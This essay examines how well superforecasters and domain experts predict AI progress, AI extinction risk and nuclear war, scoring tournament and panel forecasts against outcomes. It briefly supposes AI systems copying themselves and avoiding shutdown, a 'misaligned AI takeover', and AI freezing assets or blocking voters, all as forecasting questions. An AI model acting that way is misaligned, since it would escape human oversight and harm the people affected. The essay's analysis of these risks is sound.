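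Each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the problem. Both groups put the chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 at about 90%. They also did not expect very different things before 2030. One of the best near-term questions they found for narrowing their disagreement was whether independent evaluators would discover that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. On average, learning the answer would narrow a typical pair's disagreement from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

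The two groups differed most in their starting points. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants began from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, and they put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group's median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. The groups nearly agreed about the next thousand years, however, with the concerned group giving a 40% chance and the skeptics a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or leave people with very low well-being.

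This makes Tetlock's norm hard to apply, because it relies on waiting and scoring forecasts to settle disputes. If two camps expect nearly the same things to happen by 2030, their scores in 2030 will provide little evidence about which is right about 2100.

### The first 38 results

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Only 0.18 standard deviations separated the most accurate group of participants from the least accurate, while a sample of the educated public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual forecasters did not beat a rule that predicted no change or one that continued the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events,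 which did not happen. The participants' median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's and perhaps slightly better than the no-change rule, but not better than the trend rule.

On AI, the groups were not level. These are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened on three benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad:

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
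|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On green technology, by contrast, the superforecasters were closer. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. Superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide would be captured from the air, but the superforecasters' error was smaller. They had expected slower change than the experts in both fields, which made them less accurate on AI. That looks more like general caution than an understanding of which technologies would advance quickly.

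AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the olympiad in July 2025. The penalties for the two forecasts, worked out from the probabilities above, are:

- Brier score: superforecasters (1 − 0.023)² = 0.955, experts (1 − 0.086)² = 0.835
- Log score: superforecasters −ln(0.023) = 3.77, experts −ln(0.086) = 2.45

The superforecasters' penalty is 14% higher than the experts' on the Brier score and 54% higher on the log score. On the log score, the gap between two forecasts depends on the ratio of the probabilities they gave the outcome, and the experts gave it 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. By Bayes' rule, the result should multiply a reader's odds in favor of the experts' forecast by the same ratio, so someone who started at even odds should now favor it by 3.7 to 1.

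Multiplying the ratios for all four questions gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favor. That would be nearly decisive if the questions were independent, but they all depended heavily on how fast language models improved. Anyone who misjudged that speed was likely to miss all four, so the results are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

The institute also checked whether the more accurate participants gave higher or lower estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This is the most direct test so far of the claim that accuracy carries over to the distant future, and it supports neither side. But the test is weak, because thirty-eight questions measure an individual's skill poorly, and that noise could hide a real relationship.

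### Faster than almost everyone expected

Participants in the tournament stopped updating their forecasts on October 31, 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. More recent forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the institute launched in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including leading computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and staff of AI companies. Sixty superforecasters and a sample of the public answer the same monthly surveys. Experts and superforecasters mostly agreed in the early surveys, and where they differed, the experts tended to expect more progress.

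Both groups often underestimated how fast AI would improve. In a late 2025 survey, the median expert predicted that the best AI would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. That score comes from only 15 problems, so it is noisy.

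By spring 2026, superforecasters expected AI to advance about as fast as experts did, and on some questions faster. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares forecasts, made nine months apart, of AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale. Superforecasters raised their average by 0.39 and experts by 0.20. Assuming AGI comes this century, superforecasters now expected it in 2047 and experts in 2050. Superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, and experts by 2030. AI still progressed faster than both groups expected. They predicted that by the end of 2026 it would complete tasks of about three and a half hours with 80% success, but the evaluation group METR had already measured just over three hours before the survey closed in May.

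In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), published in October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd, a member of the panel, compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they promised within six months tended to arrive in six to 18. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. The panel's median expert expected AI in 2030 to score 75% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, but it reached 94% by September 2026.

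Todd's comparison is much looser than a tournament. He chose the forecasts himself, and he had argued in 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030. Company leaders rarely give probabilities, so they are hard to score, and allowing them three times as long as they predicted is generous. Forecasts over shorter periods have done better than his title implies. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median respondent to one survey expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath for 2025, and the result was 40.7%.

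### The Millennium Prize question

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes for solving seven famous problems, and mathematicians had since solved only one. In August and September 2025 LEAP asked how likely AI was to solve another, or to help substantially. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) the median expert gave 10% by 2027, 20.4% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The superforecasters' median for 2030 was nearly the same, at 20.5%.

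About a year later, in September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow. Other forecasters had been further off. More than a thousand AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054, and Todd had put the chance by the end of 2027 at 7%. The 17 people who answered Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) gave a median date of December 2035, though that question required the AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal.

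Panelists who gave low probabilities often pointed to the base rate of one solution in 25 years. Those who gave high probabilities often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving a problem and might need a year or a year and a half. His timing was nearly right, though another company solved one first. The president of the Clay Institute, as much an expert on these problems as anyone, said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious.

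The official scores for this question may mislead. The Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before it recognizes a solution, so the question cannot resolve as "yes" before late 2028. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster on the panel, noticed this rule and gave only 2% for 2027, as he explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He will get a near-perfect Brier score of 0.0004. Someone who foresaw the breakthrough but missed the rule and said 50% would get 0.25. Mayland also gave 40% for 2030, about twice the panel's median, so he took the possibility seriously. But his score for 2027 will reflect how carefully he read the rules, which is a real forecasting skill but not the one that people worried about AI are looking for.

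### What the misses say about the risk

The experts can argue that they understood the trend. They gave the eventual benchmark results two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did, while the superforecasters relied on base rates that assume the world changes slowly. The skeptics' low estimates of extinction risk rest on the same assumption, so its failure on AI progress counts against those estimates too. Even a large crowd with a good general record may struggle on this subject. Open Philanthropy found that Metaculus users only narrowly beat chance in a contest on AI progress, worse than they usually do on similar kinds of questions.

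But the superforecasters' misses were about the speed of AI progress, and most of their disagreement with experts about extinction has other causes. Even when both groups assumed AGI by 2070, the experts' estimate of the risk was six times the superforecasters'. An expert who correctly predicts that AI will soon win mathematics medals can still be wrong that it will kill everyone. Experts also badly underestimated the chance of the olympiad result, putting it at less than one in eleven, and they did no better than superforecasters on the Millennium question.

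About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People often enter the study of AI risk because they think the risk is high, so the experts' high estimates partly reflect who chose the field. They may still be right, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

Some good forecasters are worried about AI too, so it is hard to treat the dispute as one between good forecasters and worried experts. In 2022, 11 members of Samotsvety, a group with an outstanding record in forecasting contests, put the chance of a "misaligned AI takeover" by 2100 at 25%. That is about 66 times the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction, but most of the difference may come from the questions. A takeover need not kill everyone, and Samotsvety's estimate assumed that no other catastrophe would come before advanced AI.

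A closer comparison assumes AGI by 2070. On that assumption, Samotsvety put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 38%, with no deadline, and the tournament's superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2200 at 3%. Existential catastrophe is still the broader category. One reader, commenting on the institute's report of the adversarial collaboration, thought extinction perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general. Dividing Samotsvety's figure by five gives about 8%. Five of the 11 members had not been deeply involved in effective altruism before they joined, and their estimate was 23%, or about 5% after the same adjustment. That is not far from 3%, though the factor of five is one person's guess.

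Samotsvety members' answers to the takeover question ranged from 3% to 91.5%, even though they had strong forecasting records and had discussed the same report on AI risk together over several weeks. A reader who decided to trust proven forecasters would still have to choose among them.

Eli Lifland, one of the group's founders, has since co-written *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress whose forecasts anyone can check. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on the scenario's numerical measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised the estimate to 75%. They were grading their own work, but the result shows that a forecaster with a strong record can overestimate the pace of progress as well as underestimate it.

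### Choosing questions that bear on the dispute

The tournament's near-term questions were mostly poor tests of views about extinction. The most and least worried participants agreed to a surprising extent on 45 shorter-run indicators, and when people make similar forecasts, scoring them cannot show who has better judgment. The institute proposes looking for near-term questions whose answers would change people's minds about the long run, and scoring people on those.

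In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters. Each gave a probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100 and named plausible earlier events that would substantially change that probability. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely extinction would be if the event did or didn't happen.

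Such answers let one calculate a question's "value of information", which depends on how far the answer would move someone and how likely that answer is. In an example from the adversarial collaboration, a person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% thinks there is a 20% chance of some reassuring event by 2030. If it happens, the estimate falls to 6.2%; if not, it rises to 29.7%. The two estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average 25%, but the person expects to learn something either way. An event that would change the estimate greatly but almost certainly won't happen has little value by this measure.

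Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. One of the best was whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country would do something like freeze the assets of 1% of the population for over a year, or stop 5% of voting-age citizens from voting in a national election. The raters judged it 3.55% as informative as learning whether extinction would happen. A well-known bet on whether a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029 scored 0.27%.

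So even the better questions would settle only a little, and they might not settle it for everyone. Superforecasters found questions about concrete harm most useful, while experts also valued questions about whether developers could make AI pursue the goals they intended. There were only eight raters, and the method took more than 20 interviews. AI systems that forecast as well as superforecasters could make the method far less laborious, but it depends on conditional forecasts, which *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists first among the abilities these systems have yet to prove.

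People may also be poor judges of what would change their minds. A skeptic can say that a frozen bank account would raise their estimate of the probability of extinction tenfold, and then find reasons why that case doesn't count. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking, as the questions begin to resolve in 2030, whether forecasters update as much as they said they would.

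## Scored forecasters and domain experts on nuclear war

Nuclear weapons have existed for eighty years, so forecasters know far more about them than about future AI. But no country has ever used one against a nuclear-armed enemy, which leaves forecasters with no past cases to count.

In March 2022, two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, the forecasting group Samotsvety considered whether people should leave London. Five of its members and three other forecasters with good records estimated the risk that someone who stayed would die in a nuclear explosion within a month. Their combined estimate was 24 in a million. For a person with 50 years left to live, that means losing about ten hours of life on average, and the group did not recommend leaving.

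Later that month J. Peter Scoblic published a critique, prepared with a member of Tetlock's research team. Scoblic is a nuclear policy specialist at the think tank New America and had worked in the Senate on the approval of New START, a US–Russian arms control treaty. His estimate was about 370 in a million, some 15 times higher, which would cost the same person almost a week of life. Both estimates multiply four probabilities:

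| Step | Samotsvety | Scoblic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO and Russia have a nuclear exchange within a month | 0.067% | 0.104% | 1.6 |
| If so, a nuclear weapon hits London | 18% | 65% | 3.6 |
| If so, an informed reader has failed to get out | 25% | 70% | 2.8 |
| If so, the explosion kills a person in central London | 78% | 78% | 1 |
| All four multiplied | 0.0024% | 0.037% | about 15 |

For his first figure, Scoblic estimated a 5% chance that NATO and Russia would fight a conventional war within a year, with at least 100 soldiers killed, and a 25% chance that it would turn nuclear. Multiplying these gives 1.25% a year, compared with Samotsvety's 0.8%. The two sides therefore nearly agreed on the likelihood of a nuclear exchange, and disagreed most about whether anyone could stop it from spreading.

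### Whether a nuclear war would spread

Samotsvety's 18% implies an 82% chance that London survives even after NATO and Russia have begun a nuclear war. Scoblic replied that strategists have argued about this since the early cold war and that nobody has the data for a confident answer. He was pessimistic himself, because Russian doctrine calls for strikes on "administrative and political centers", of which London has many, and because each side would have a reason to fire first, before its weapons were destroyed on the ground. He quoted General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, who said in 2018 that the command's annual exercise always ends in global nuclear war.

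Scoblic also put the risk of war higher than Samotsvety did. Samotsvety thought the risk had fallen since the cold war, partly because of "new de-escalation methods", but it linked to a page about the Washington–Moscow hotline, which dates from 1963. Meanwhile most of the arms control treaties that had made each side's forces predictable to the other had collapsed, including those on missile defense and intermediate-range missiles.

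Samotsvety answered that ignorance about escalation does not imply a probability near 50%. It listed four outcomes: a one-off accident, containment in Ukraine, containment in Europe, and escalation to places like London. Someone with no idea which to expect should give each one 25%. The probability for the last should be lower still, because a strike on London would probably bring a British strike on Moscow, which both sides would want to avoid.

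Scoblic pointed out that this method can produce almost any number. For example, splitting "containment in Ukraine" into one battlefield, one region and the whole country lowers London's share. He was right, but his own suggestion that 50% would be a reasonable answer has the same problem, because it amounts to splitting the possibilities into two.

### How much of the gap the reply closes

Samotsvety also thought its readers would leave London much earlier than Scoblic assumed, and it questioned his baseline of 0.38% a year for a US–Russian nuclear exchange. That figure was the ordinary average of estimates collected by the researcher Luisa Rodríguez. Samotsvety preferred the geometric mean of odds, which gives 0.13%. For two estimates, this means multiplying their odds and taking the square root. If one person says 1% and another 0.01%, the ordinary average is about 0.5%, while the geometric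 mean is about 0.1%, because the higher estimate has less influence.

By Samotsvety's own figures, these two points explain only part of the 15-fold difference between its estimate and Scoblic's, although it said they accounted for all of it. Earlier departure accounts for a factor of about 3 and the change of average for a factor of 1.5 to 3, which together make a factor of roughly 4 to 8. Adjusting for both would lower Scoblic's estimate to between 44 and 88 in a million, still about two to four times Samotsvety's.

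Even this is generous, because Scoblic's final estimate did not use the baseline. He said he would raise the 0.38% to 0.65%, but then built his forecast from the 5% and the 25%. If he had adopted Samotsvety's figures for both a nuclear exchange and escape, his estimate would still have been 3.6 times as high as theirs, and the difference would have come entirely from their different escalation figures.

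Samotsvety's answer depended heavily on how it averaged its individual forecasts, which ranged from 0.0001 to 112.5 in a million. The group dropped the highest and lowest before combining the rest, which gave 24 in a million. With them included, the answer would have been 3.1 in a million, because a single tiny forecast pulls a geometric mean down sharply.

Scoblic conceded that using the geometric mean would lower his probability of nuclear war "a bit". He had taken the question to be about escaping after a nuclear war had begun, and he agreed that readers who left at the first warning signs would have a better chance than he had given them. But he wondered how many would stay away for months, and he did not change his mind about escalation.

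In October 2022, with Russia losing ground, Samotsvety raised its estimate that a nuclear weapon would hit London from about 0.012% for a month to about 0.02% for the next one to three months. It put the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a year at 16%, with individual forecasts ranging from 0.5% to 42%. When the forecasters estimated London's risk for October directly, they gave 0.066%, over three times what they got by multiplying the probabilities of the steps. The direct estimate should have been lower, because it left out wars that took longer than a month to spread. Samotsvety also misquoted Scoblic in the update, reporting his 5% chance of a conventional war within a year as a 5% chance of a nuclear exchange within a month.

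The forecasters acknowledged these difficulties. One wrote that careful work with base rates was "less applicable" here. Nuño Sempere, who wrote up the forecasts, regretted not deferring more to a former senior US official who had given a 20% chance of Russian nuclear use by the end of the year. Russia did not use a nuclear weapon, so lower forecasts scored better, but a single outcome is weak evidence that 20% was unreasonable.

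### What a year of peace is worth

Suppose a year passes without a nuclear exchange between NATO and Russia. Samotsvety gave that outcome a probability of 99.2% and Scoblic gave it 98.75%. By Bayes' rule, the result should multiply a reader's odds in Samotsvety's favor by

$$\frac{0.992}{0.9875} \approx 1.0046$$

At that rate, it would take about 150 peaceful years to double the credibility of Samotsvety's forecast relative to Scoblic's. A nuclear exchange would favor Scoblic, but only by 1.25 to 0.8, or about 1.6 to 1. Their disagreement about escalation could be tested faster, but only during a nuclear war. London's survival would then favor Samotsvety by 2.3 to 1, and its destruction would favor Scoblic by 3.6 to 1. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whose own estimate fell between theirs, called scoring rules and wagers "essentially useless here" in *Ukraine Post #8*.

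Forecasts of less drastic events are easier to score. Metaculus's *Nuclear Risk Tournament* offered prizes only on questions that closed by the end of 2023, and moved those resolving in 2030 or later to a separate project. *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (Wehsener, Walker and colleagues, 2022) reports that Metaculus's professional forecasters gave an 8% chance of a Chinese nuclear test by 2028 and a 5% chance that China would drop its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. The test forecast could still be hard to score, because the forecasters thought China might hold a test that the public never heard about. And someone good at predicting tests may have no special insight into how leaders would behave after a nuclear strike.

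### Whether the probabilities mean anything

Scoblic also quoted James Acton, a physicist by training who co-directs the nuclear policy program at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, whose doubt was more basic. Acton believes in forecasting and had studied nuclear weapons for more than 15 years, but he said of the probability of nuclear use, "I can't even estimate the order of magnitude."

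Samotsvety thought Laplace's rule of succession could at least provide a starting point. If something has not happened in *n* years, the rule gives it a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of happening in the next year. Sempere counted from 1953, which gives 1/71 a year, or about 0.12% a month, and then halved the result because he thought the rule tends to overestimate. Both monthly forecasts of a nuclear exchange, Samotsvety's 0.067% and Scoblic's 0.104%, fall between the halved figure of 0.06% and the original, so their disagreement is smaller than the effect of this one rough adjustment. Scoblic asked whether anyone had tested such methods on rare events.

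In an essay for Metaculus in April 2023, Acton partly changed his mind. He still thought nuclear forecasting was very difficult, but now thought it worth doing because officials already rely on unstated guesses. Arming Ukraine to attack Crimea could be sensible if the chance of a Russian nuclear response were 0.01%, but would be much harder to defend if it were 10%. He remained doubtful about estimates of the chance of a NATO–Russian nuclear exchange over the next 50 years, because even the most likely route to nuclear war can change within months. Before the invasion he had thought the main danger was NATO intervention, and a year later he thought it was Crimea.

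US officials use numerical estimates of nuclear risk. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) cites the journalist Bob Woodward's report that in autumn 2022 US intelligence estimated a 50% chance of Russian nuclear use if Ukraine surrounded Russian troops in Kherson. The paper also describes three workshops in 2024, where 36 participants, including nuclear specialists, country experts and skilled forecasters, estimated how crises set in 2029 might escalate. In one scenario involving China, the highest and lowest estimates of the chance of all-out nuclear war differed by twenty orders of magnitude.

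Part of the reason is that small disagreements about each step multiply. Someone who puts the chance of escalation at 10% for each of five steps gets 1 in 100,000 for all five, while someone who puts it at 1% gets 1 in 10 billion. Some participants also struggled with conditional probabilities. The estimates showed no relationship to expertise, but they varied so much that a fivefold gap between experts and forecasters would be easy to miss.

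In about two-thirds of cases, participants thought a nuclear war was more likely to stop at a lower level than escalate to a higher one. This result is closer to Samotsvety's view than to Scoblic's. However, the workshops counted even a test over the open sea as nuclear use, and such a test is much easier to contain than an exchange that has already killed people in NATO countries.

### Larger groups

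The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 also asked about nuclear war. These are the medians that the Forecasting Research Institute reports:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Nuclear experts |
|---|---|---|
| A nuclear weapon kills over 1,000 people by 2030 | 4% | 4.5% |
| Nuclear weapons kill over 10% of humanity by 2050 | 1.83% | 3.4% |
| Nuclear weapons kill over 10% of humanity by 2100 | 4% | 8% |
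| Nuclear weapons cause human extinction by 2100 | 0.074% | 0.55% |

The forecasters and experts almost agreed about nuclear use, but their estimates differed by a factor of two for catastrophe and a factor of seven for extinction. The experts' figures come from only 13 people on catastrophe and four on nuclear use. Still, the pattern suggests that the groups disagreed more about what would follow the use of nuclear weapons than about whether leaders would use them. Many participants were unsure about nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests. Some thought a war between India and Pakistan could cause one, while others doubted that even a global war would.

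In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster 1%, while a sample of the US public said 10%. If no such catastrophe happens, the outcome will favor the superforecasters only slightly, because the median superforecaster gave it a 99% chance and the median expert 95%, a ratio of about 1.04 to 1.

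The superforecasters' 1% is hard to reconcile with the 2022 tournament, where their median was 1.83% for a far worse event, the death of more than 800 million people by 2050. The five extra years cannot explain the higher probability. Different people took part, and they may have been less worried in 2024 than in the first year of the Ukraine war. Still, the fivefold gap between groups means less when the superforecasters' own answers shift this much.

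Experts appear to have overestimated the risk of a nuclear attack before, though this can't be proven. Williams and colleagues cite a 2005 survey in which the median forecast among 79 security experts was a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack occurred, but that outcome favors a 5% forecast over the experts' 20% by only 1.2 to 1.

The groups agreed more closely on what would reduce the risk. Both favored a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states, and having each state review how it might use its weapons by accident. The median expert estimated that six proposed policies together would cut the risk by 50%, and the median superforecaster estimated 42%. Respondents attached less importance to two much-discussed reforms, a no-first-use policy and ending the US president's sole authority to launch, according to a Harvard Kennedy School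 seminar abstract, *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* (2025).

### Forecasts scored after 25 years

As a sideline to *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock asked people in 1988 and 1997 which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked which borders would change. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored the answers after 2022 in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

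Specialists forecast nuclear proliferation more accurately than non-specialists, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. Most of the difference came from discrimination. When specialists put a country's chance of going nuclear above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-specialists. Expertise made no significant difference to forecasts about borders, where specialists scored 0.097 and non-specialists 0.092.

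The study is rare evidence that anyone can forecast politics 25 years ahead, but it is limited by small numbers. Proliferation specialists made up four of the 13 forecasters in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997, and only three countries on the list, India, Pakistan and North Korea, became declared nuclear powers. The other forecasters were well-informed generalists with no record of scored forecasts, so the study doesn't show whether specialists would have beaten superforecasters.

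In 1997 Tetlock also asked for the probability that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat. On this question the specialists were less worried, giving an average of 11% for the next 25 years, against 18% for the others. They scored better because no nuclear war occurred. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that a nuclear war before 2007 would have given the specialists a worse Brier score than the others, 0.85 against 0.73. The two groups gave almost the same probability for the next hundred years, 40% and 42%, so knowing which group had been more accurate so far would not help anyone choose between their forecasts for 2097.

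Tetlock and colleagues recommend the log score for catastrophes because it heavily penalizes confident forecasts that turn out wrong, which should discourage forecasters from carelessly assigning tiny probabilities. But as long as no nuclear war occurs, a forecaster who gives it a 0.1% chance will score better than one who gives it 1%, even under the log score.
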